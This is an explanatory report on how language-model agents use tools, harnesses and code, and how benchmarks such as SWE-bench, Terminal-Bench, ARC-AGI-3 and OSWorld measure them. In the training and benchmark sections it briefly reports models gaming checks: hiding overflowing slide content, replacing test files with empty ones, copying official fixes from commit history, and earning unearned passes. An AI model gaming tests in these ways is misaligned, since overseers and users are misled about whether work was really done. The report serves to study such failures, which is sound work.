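# Language models with tools, browsers and code: what they can do, and how surveys and compute thresholds track it

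## How a language model acts through tools, a browser and a code environment

A large language model is a neural network that produces a likely continuation of its input, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, now also search the web, run programs, edit files and operate a computer through its screen. They do this as agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and continues until it stops or something stops it.

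*Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a course lecture by Lambert, gives two examples of requests for which text alone falls short. In the first, a user asks who the president is today. The model's training data end at some date, so its answer may be out of date, but a single search would settle the question. In the second, a user asks the model to move every research paper in a downloads folder to another folder, with dates in the file names, which it cannot do just by writing an answer.

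Tools close both gaps, but they complicate measurement because an agent's performance depends on both the model and the harness. The harness is the software around the model, including its tools, instructions, memory handling, retries and limits. Some authors call it a "scaffold". Lambert notes that the same model behaves very differently in different harnesses, so a test score measures the model and harness together.

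### The agent loop

OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI runs on the user's own machine, and its loop is typical. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, the user's request, a description of the working folder and its permissions, and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a short description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool takes. For example, the shell tool, which runs commands on the computer, requires a command and optionally accepts a working directory and a time limit.

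The harness sends this prompt to the model, which produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If the model produces a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a call. As Lambert puts it, the model can only emit tokens. The harness carries out every action on a file or website, so permissions and sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what a program can reach) belong to the harness.

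In an invented example, similar to one in ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a model fixes a bug in four tool calls. A user complains that a booking program charges for one night too many. The model reads the file `booking.py` and gets back text that includes the line `nights = (end - start).days + 1`. It then runs the program's tests, and one fails with a message that it expected 3 and got 4. The model deletes the `+ 1` and runs the tests again. They pass, so it writes a closing message and the loop ends. If the tests had failed again, the new error text would have gone into the prompt, and the model could have used it in its next attempt.

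Between calls the model may also write out its reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard description. At step *t* the agent chooses an action *a*ₜ based on its context *c*ₜ, which contains all its earlier actions and observations plus the latest observation. *ReAct* added free text to the possible actions and called such a text a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It only adds to the context, so that later steps can use a plan or an interim conclusion.

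### Kinds of tool

Function calling is tool use in which each call's arguments must fit a declared schema, usually written in JSON, a common notation for structured data. Software can therefore check a call before running it. A developer can use function calling to let a model look up today's weather for a pair of coordinates, read a customer's order history or issue a refund. Developers must anticipate what the model will need, because it can do only what somebody has written a function for.

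Code execution loosens that limit. The tool is now an interpreter or a command line, and the model writes the program it needs. Lambert's example is printing π to 50 digits: recitation from memory risks a wrong digit, while a dozen lines of code compute the answer. The gain is larger for programming itself. Coding agents can run what they have just written, correct the errors and try experiments, as Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, points out. (The distinction is one of use more than of format: Codex declares its shell to the model as one more function with a schema.)

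Search and browsing give a language model facts from after its training data ends, along with sources that a reader can check. A search tool returns results or passages, and a browser also lets the model open them and read further. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system built at OpenAI, in which the model's commands included searching, clicking a link, finding a phrase on the page, scrolling, and quoting a passage for later reference.

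Computer use means operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The harness sends the model a screenshot or the structure of a page, the model returns an action such as a click at a certain point, and the harness performs the action and sends back the new screen. This lets the model use software that has no interface for other programs. However, a form that one function call would submit may take a dozen clicks, each of which needs its own screenshot and could go wrong.

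### Context limits, sub-agents and shared protocols

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one pass, input and output together. An agent may make hundreds of calls for one request, and a single long web page or log file can fill much of the window. Long conversations also raise costs, because the harness resends the whole history with every call. If each of 100 rounds adds 1,000 tokens, the last prompt is 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent about five million in all. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which reuses the earlier computation when the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. The cost of running the model then grows roughly in line with the length of the conversation.

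When the conversation history nears the context limit, the harness shortens it. In Codex, users at first had to type a command that made the model summarise the conversation, and the summary replaced the history. Codex now does this automatically past a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted item meant to preserve more of the model's understanding of the conversation. The earlier WebGPT started each step with a fresh context, and its only memory of previous steps was a written summary of the current state. In both systems, the agent loses any detail the summary leaves out unless it looks it up again.

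Another remedy is to divide the work among several models. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a central model that breaks a task into parts, assigns them to worker models and combines their results. Each worker, or sub-agent, has its own context, so it can read twenty files without filling the central model's context window. However, the central model must then rely solely on the worker's report.

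The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to applications, which lets the maker of a tool write one interface for many applications. Anthropic published it as open source in November 2024, according to McCaffrey (2026), *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*. An MCP server wraps a capability, such as a company database, and offers tools, data and prompt templates. A client in the user's application passes the model's calls to the server. Anthropic has since donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*.

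The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 made each request self-contained, so that any copy of a server can answer it. According to the project's release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), a server that must keep track of something between calls issues an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument. Servers now also list their tools in a fixed order, which matters because caching depends on an exact match. Bolin reports that an early version of Codex broke that match by listing MCP tools inconsistently.

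The post puts downloads of the main MCP software kits at close to half a billion a month. An unknown share of these come from automated builds, so the figure is evidence of wide adoption among developers but a poor guide to how many agents are in use. Security remains uneven. Codex sandboxes its own shell tool but not tools connected through MCP, which have to enforce their own limits. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) listed agent identity and security among its priorities.

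### A short history

The main pieces arrived within about five years. In December 2021, WebGPT answered questions using a text-only browser. ReAct, in October 2022, interleaved reasoning with actions, using at most a few worked examples in the prompt. In February 2023, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to decide when to call a calculator, a search engine or a calendar. A month later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* announced tools for ChatGPT, including a code interpreter that ran Python in what TechCrunch described as a sandboxed, firewalled environment. OpenAI has since retired the plugins. Anthropic released a trial version of computer use in October 2024. Research agents, which browse at length and write up what they find, followed in 2025, as did coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five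 minutes*, places an inflection point for coding in November 2025, though he concedes that his ranking of the models that month rested mostly on "vibes". By 2026, coding agents routinely chained many calls to read, edit and test code within a single request.

### How developers train models to use tools

Much of ReAct's appeal was that it needed no training. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the method's success in a text game of household tasks to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task. Small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disrupted the results. Yao and colleagues had themselves found that training helped. After training on 3,000 successful ReAct traces, a model with 8 billion parameters did better than one with 62 billion that was only prompted.

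A model learns from such traces by imitation. Nakano and colleagues needed this method because their starting model, GPT-3, had no information about which browser commands were valid. They recorded about 6,000 examples of people answering questions in the same browser and trained the model to reproduce the commands. Toolformer used almost no human examples. As Lambert summarises the method, the model inserted candidate tool calls into ordinary text, software executed them, and the researchers kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model on the text with those calls included.

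Imitation teaches a model the format and the usual moves, but the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is weaker at teaching exploration and recovery from errors. Since about 2024, researchers have turned increasingly to reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In the version that now dominates, a program scores the attempts, for example by running a test suite. Willison (2025), in *2025*, dates the boom in this method to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024.

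Training a model to use tools requires an environment for each task, with files, working services and a checker. Lambert reports that the developers of Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, created more than 51 million sandboxes during its training. As they put more computation into this stage, the model's scores rose and so did the average number of steps it took per task, which suggests that training teaches a model to persist over many calls. Training can also tie a skill to one harness. In an NVIDIA experiment that Lambert cites, a model gained 22.6 percentage points on a coding test when it trained in a harness it had handled badly, and 0.6 points when it trained on the same tasks in one it already knew.

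All this favours verifiable tasks, those whose success a program can check. A test suite can check a bug fix in seconds, at little cost, as many times as training requires. No program could check WebGPT's long answers in this way, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a second model to predict which one people would prefer. The same method can be used for essays or advice, but it costs more, and the first model can learn to exploit the second, which is only a stand-in for human judgement. Fast progress is therefore most likely on verifiable tasks, and it may outpace progress elsewhere. Even in programming, tests cover only part of the job. Anthropic warns that they establish whether code functions, while people still have to review whether it suits the wider system.

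A model can pass a check without doing the task. Lambert describes a model being trained to design slides that hid overflowing content so that a slide would measure correctly. Lambert also describes terminal agents that replaced test files with empty ones. Developers respond by tightening the checker. One team deletes the later history of a software project from the sandbox because it contains the official fix.

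### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability 99%, errors are independent, and none are corrected. The probability that all 100 steps succeed is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a task of 69 steps, it is about 50%. If each step instead succeeds with probability 99.9%, the probability doesn't fall to 50% until 693 steps, so under these assumptions a seemingly small gain in reliability makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

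Real agents break the assumption about repair. In the bug fix above, the failed test exposed the error and the second run confirmed the cure. Anthropic, which names compounding errors as a risk of autonomy, advises that an agent should get such "ground truth" from its environment at every step. The effect is easy to work out. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds at first, *d* the chance that the agent notices a failure, and *r* the chance that a single retry then works. Each step now succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*dr*. With *p* at 99%, 100 steps come out as follows (this is arithmetic, not measurement):

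| Failures noticed (*d*) | Retries that work (*r*) | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37% |
| 50% | 99% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

A model that notices an error may still not recover from it, because a retry may fail for the same reason as the first attempt. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed ReAct runs on a question-answering test and attributed 47% of the failures to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They attributed another 23% to unhelpful search results. Those runs used 2022 models working from a prompt, and training on whole tasks is meant to correct this weakness, but the table shows how much depends on correcting it.

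Some steps, such as deleting a database, may also be impossible to undo. For these cases, the July 2026 version of MCP lets a tool stop partway through a call and return a request for the user's confirmation before it acts.

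## The same model with and without tools

To measure how much the harness contributes to a score, researchers keep the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) fixed and change only the harness. Any difference in score beyond chance then comes from the harness.

### GLM-5.1 on 100 coding tasks

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a controlled study of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When the researchers changed the tools, context and feedback available to the model, its success rate on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with hidden tests, rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. These two figures do not show how much each change contributed. Feedback alone may do little. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compared three kinds of feedback on 55 coding tasks, with five runs each, and found no measurable difference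 (p = 0.61), though it tested other models.

If each condition were a single run on its own sample of 100 tasks, the standard error of the 13-point gain would be √(0.525 × 0.475/100 + 0.655 × 0.345/100), or 6.9 points. The 95% interval would then run from about −0.5 to 26.5 points, which just includes zero, so luck could account for the whole gain.

That calculation probably overstates the noise. A single pass-or-fail run on 100 tasks cannot produce 52.5%, so each figure must average at least two runs. Also, if both conditions used the same tasks, differences in difficulty cancel out, and only the tasks whose outcome changed add noise. A case study in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many outcomes change. A model with fixed weights attempted 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, the second time with extra instructions. It solved 52 tasks each time, but only 37 were the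 same, so 30 outcomes (a fifth of the total) changed.

Suppose a fifth of GLM-5.1's tasks also flipped at random, ten in each direction, and the new harness added 13 more successes. It would then gain 23 tasks and lose 10. The standard error of the net gain would be √(33 − 13²/100), or 5.6 tasks, giving a 95% interval of about 2 to 24 points. Averaging two runs would narrow the interval somewhat. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it could explain most of it.

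The interval is also valid only if nobody picked the new harness because it scored well on these tasks. In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote GPT-5.4's harness over several rounds. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT-5.4 solved in at least one of two attempts rose from 45.5% to 63.6% by the third round, then fell to 50.9% by the fifth. Reporting only the best round would give a gain of about 18 points, compared with about 5 at the last round.

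The usual protection is to hold some tasks back. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.1, propose small edits to its own harness after software had grouped its failures by cause. They kept an edit only if it raised the score on the visible tasks, the held-out tasks or both, and lowered it on neither. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, GLM-5's held-out pass rate rose from 42.9% to 57.1%. All nine combinations of model and benchmark improved on both sets, but the selection rule made that likely, because the held-out scores helped decide which edits were kept.

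*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tested its harnesses on the five benchmarks used in the search and on four that were not. On the first five, the harness that GLM-5.3 developed scored 5.26 points above a 49-line starting version, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the other four, the researchers observed no drop, which is a weaker result than a gain.

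### Which models gain most from a better harness

Elaborate harnesses seem to help less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) used mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line, as the baseline on SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands, a fuller harness, added 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 with the later Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper attributes this to a strong model's ability to solve many tasks with a simple harness. Very weak models may also gain little, because they cannot use the extra features reliably.

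Results from October 2026 mostly fit this pattern. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference, and that was 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. The choice of harness can also affect token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

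Small differences between harnesses also need to be compared with the variation between repeated runs of the same harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash solved 22 of 45 hard tasks in its first run with one harness and 19 in its second. It solved 20 and then 18 with another harness, and 18 both times with a third. A researcher who ran each harness once could have reported a gap of four tasks between harnesses, but rerunning the first harness unchanged shifted its result by three.

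For some models, large gaps between harnesses remain even when the tests are repeated. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested three models in seven harnesses, with three runs on each of 350 tasks, and found a 24.3-point gap between harnesses for Qwen 3.6-flash. A good harness therefore doesn't add a fixed number of points.

### Two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's maker published two sets of results for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, along with the cost of each run (rounded below to the nearest thousand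 dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

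The harnesses differ in memory. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations, as Codex does. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points higher than its score at the highest setting on the Standard harness.

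OpenAI had found the same weakness in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move, and it gradually lost the record of its earlier moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show an even larger effect.

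The Standard result suits comparisons between models because every model gets the same minimal interface. On that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and the new model scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the harness.

The Provider Adapter result is useful to a developer who wants to know what Astra can do with the features OpenAI sells alongside it. It is a poor basis for ranking because all six settings score between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the benchmark is nearly saturated. The effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

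Memory handling also matters on other long tasks, though the gain can be smaller. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that GLM-5.1 scored 68.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and 79.3% with context management. The model could browse in both cases.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of difficult academic questions written by experts. A model can answer them from memory and reasoning alone, or with tools such as search and code. GLM-5.1 scored 31.0% without tools, according to Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results, and 52.3% with tools, according to the release summary *GLM-5.1 Excels in Long-Horizon Agentic Coding*. Both figures are second-hand and appear to come from the developer's own tests. If they are accurate, tools raised the score by 21 points, a net gain equal to about 31% of the questions the model missed without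 them.

Runs with and without tools may also differ in other ways. The successor's model card, reproduced in AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.2*, sets a general limit of 163,840 generated tokens but allows 300,000 tokens of context for HLE with tools. A score with tools can therefore also reflect a larger token budget. The score also doesn't show whether the model gained more from looking things up or from calculating.

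Leaked answers may also raise scores with tools. HLE's questions and answers are public, so a search may return the answer itself instead of evidence the model could use to derive it. If search turned up published answers to 3% of the questions GLM-5.1 would otherwise miss, its score would rise by about 2 points. Leaks would have to cover 31% of the questions it would otherwise miss to explain the whole gain. Evaluators can reduce the risk by blocking sites that host the questions and checking the logs for pages that contain them.

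Leaks are one of several ways a model can pass a test without solving the task, and some models do this more often than others. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classed 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 78 passes as unearned, but none of GPT-6 Astra's 68.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A 20-point gain on HLE is not the same amount of progress as a 20-point gain on a coding test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, used to train a model.

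In the ReAct experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters that had further training on ReAct traces beat a prompted model with 62 billion. Both belonged to Google's PaLM family and had trained on nearly the same amount of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text, so the larger model took about 7.75 times as much. The further training therefore improved performance on that task more than the extra compute did.

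Davidson and colleagues applied this reasoning to published results for tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and other improvements. Most of these raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. This matters for laws that regulate models by training compute, because a model can improve a great deal while its training compute barely increases.

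The conversion magnifies errors, however. If a score rises by *b* points for each tenfold increase in training compute, an improvement of *g* points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(*g*/*b*). If *b* were 10 (an invented figure), GLM-5.1's 13-point improvement would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 20. But the interval of 2 to 24 points estimated above would correspond to factors from 1.6 to about 250.

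Some gains from tools can't be matched by any amount of training compute. A model without search, for example, can't know what happened after its training data ended. The 2023 estimates also predate the large-scale training in tool environments that developers now use, so the gains and the 1% cost figure should not be taken as current. The shrinking effect of harnesses in *Beyond the Model* doesn't prove that compute-equivalent gains are shrinking, because a few points near the top of a benchmark may take as much extra compute as many points lower down.

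### Tokens, attempts and parallel agents

A finished model can also do better with more inference compute, the computation used to run it. On the Standard harness, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose with each step up in reasoning effort from low to max, but by smaller amounts each time: 21.1, 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such levelling off as typical. For coding, The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that GLM-5.2's "Max" setting used far more tokens than "High" but scored barely higher.

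A higher effort setting does not always cost more overall. Astra's cost on the Standard harness fell from $48,090 at medium effort to $26,098 at max, perhaps because longer reasoning led to fewer wasted moves. Taking more steps can also be a sign that a model is doing poorly. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a revised harness cut Kimi K3's average steps on held-out planning tasks from 23.3 to 10.1, while its score rose by 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1.

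On open-ended optimisation problems, a model's results can keep improving over very long runs. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* describes how Z.ai let GLM-5.1 work on a database with no limit on attempts. After more than 600 iterations and 6,000 tool calls, the database answered 21,500 queries a second. The company compared this with 3,547 for Claude Opus 4.6 in a 50-round run. Because the model and the number of rounds both differ, the sixfold gap does not measure how much the extra rounds helped.

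The simplest way to use more compute on a task is to attempt it again. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the probability that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 50% and four attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 94%, and the probability that all four succeed is 6%.

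Several agents working separately on the same task have the same pass@*k* as one agent making the attempts in turn, and they finish sooner. A person or program must still choose among their answers. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three models each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and a fourth model picked one of the three solutions to each. The three models averaged 76.1%, and picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have scored 84.4%. The fourth model's picks scored 78.2%, a quarter of the possible gain over the average. That was 1.4 points, or seven tasks, better than the best single model.

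Real attempts are far from independent, because a model fails some tasks every time. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that MiniMax M3, in a harness called Pi CLI, made four attempts at each of 45 SWE-bench tasks and succeeded in 52.2% of the attempts. If every attempt at every task had independently had that chance of success, the model would have solved about 95% of the tasks at least once. It solved 71.1%, or 32 tasks.

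The model's 94 successes in 180 attempts were spread over 32 tasks, so it could have solved anywhere from 0 to 20 tasks on all four attempts. The number of tasks solved at least once matters most to a programmer whose tests will catch the failures, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs to know how many tasks it solves every time.

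## Benchmarks of coding, browsing and computer use

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks for agents usually include a working environment, such as a software project, a website or a desktop, and a program that checks its final state after the agent has finished. These tests are easy to repeat, so developers quote the results at almost every launch. The scores can be misleading, though, if the instructions omit something the checker requires, or if the answers were in the model's training data. In 2026 OpenAI reported both problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents.

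### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task is based on a fault that a user reported in a post called an issue and a programmer later fixed with a proposed code change called a pull request. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix. It can read, edit and run the code before submitting its own change. A program then runs tests that the agent has not seen, including some that failed on the old code and should now pass, and others that passed before and are rerun to check that the change broke nothing else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

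The item pylint-4551 shows the procedure. Pylint checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes programmers write to state what kind of value a variable holds. In the issue, the user gave a short class whose argument `a` has the hint `str`, meaning text, and asked for a diagram showing something like `a : String`. A sensible agent would find the part of pyreverse that collects a class's attributes, add code that reads the hints, and draw the example to check the result.

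Then the hidden tests run. One test file imports three functions from pyreverse, including `get_annotation`, which was added in the official fix and is not named in the issue. If the agent put the same logic in a function called `read_hint`, Python raises an import error before running any test in the file, so the agent fails the item even if its diagram is correct.

Each item has one human solution that passes, because the tests came with it, but this does not show how people would score on the benchmark. An engineer given only the issue text would also fail pylint-4551 unless they happened to choose the same name as the original solution.

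OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines this problem. OpenAI had already tried to remove such items in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The new audit covered the 138 Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details that the issue left open, as in the Pylint example. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the issue did not describe. In sympy-18199, for instance, the issue describes only one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check all three that the original pull request fixed.

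The 59.4% figure does not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and those are the most likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole set. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

Developers have since reported higher scores. CodingFleet's *AI coding progress tracker* (2026), a vendor's blog, lists a best score of 93.9%, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Another vendor, Digital Applied (2026), found a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on a public leaderboard, though CodingFleet says Anthropic published no separate Verified score for that model. If the 93.9% covers all 500 problems, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed the missing names from each project's conventions or learned the official repairs in training.

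In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on this set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. A review by five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

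An independent audit reached a similar conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15–24% of the cases are unsolvable. Unlike OpenAI's count, this figure excludes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

Lenient tests push scores up. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% overall, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The problem OpenAI's engineers chose most often was "low-coverage tests", which an incomplete repair can pass. They chose it for 9.4% of the benchmark. Copying may account for some of the other passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models took the solution from the project's commit history, the record of all changes to its code.

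### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, a project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, tests how well agents use a command line. The agent receives a written instruction and a container, a small isolated computer system in which it may run any command. The first release (2025) had 80 tasks, including network configuration, data analysis and security work. Each task came with a human-verified solution and a set of tests to check the agent's result.

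Terminal-Bench 2.0 followed in November 2025 with 89 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports that the makers dropped easy tasks and some that nobody could reproduce, such as a YouTube download that depended on the site's changing bot defences. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier agents scored below 65%. By June 2026, OpenAI had reported 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on version 2.1, a corrected edition, and 91.9% for a mode that uses several agents at once, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026).

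Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder test from the same makers, opened in mid-2026 with 74 tasks. Agents submit work that includes database snapshots, formal proofs, engineering drawings and music scores. The best agents, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, had pass rates of 34.4% and 33.8%.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. The update removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit, so that frontier models rarely run out of time. At the end of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. The gap between first and third is about two tasks, too small to rank the three models with confidence.

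### Websites, research questions and customer service

WebArena tests an agent on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for shared software projects. Each of the 812 tasks is an instruction in ordinary language, such as to find information or change settings across several pages, and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing and navigating. A program then checks databases, page content and web addresses to see whether the site has reached the right state, and the agent may take any route to it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives success rates of 78.2% for people and 74.3% for the best agent in early 2026. The first agents completed about 14% of tasks in 2023.

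GAIA, introduced by Meta, consists of questions that a capable human assistant could answer with a browser, some files and several steps of reasoning. A program compares each short final answer with the correct one. People score 92%. The best agent on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard reached 74.5% in September 2025, but *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), gives best scores from 64.8% to 93%, depending on the harness and the money spent. The upper figure would roughly match the human score.

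OpenAI's BrowseComp is narrower. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check, so it mostly tests persistence in searching. Scores also depend on how an agent manages a long search, as GLM-5.1's gain from context management showed.

In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. It talks with a simulated customer, has tools to read and change the company's records, and must follow a written policy. If the customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, for example, the agent should leave the record unchanged. Checking the records afterwards usually shows whether the agent succeeded. According to Stanford HAI, seven leading models scored between 62.9% and 70.2% in early 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest.

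Those figures are for single attempts. τ-bench also reports pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task, its pass^*k* is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in three of four trials has a pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%, on that task.

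The measure distinguishes between agents with the same ordinary score. Suppose one agent solves half of the tasks every time, and another solves every task half of the time. Both score 50% on single attempts. When all four attempts at a task must succeed, the first still scores 50%, while the second falls to about 6%. A company could give the first agent the tasks it handles and keep the others for its staff.

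### Desktop tasks and partial credit

OSWorld gives an agent 369 tasks to complete on a real desktop with programs and files. The agent sees the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, and some tasks involve several applications. Computer science students solved about 72% of the tasks, with a median time of roughly two minutes. Early agents solved at most 12%, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 66.3%. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that GPT-5.4 has since passed the human level on desktop tasks.

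OSWorld 2.0 replaces these short tasks with 108 long workflows. In published results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in September. The two scores measure different things, so they don't show that computer use improved more than threefold in three months.

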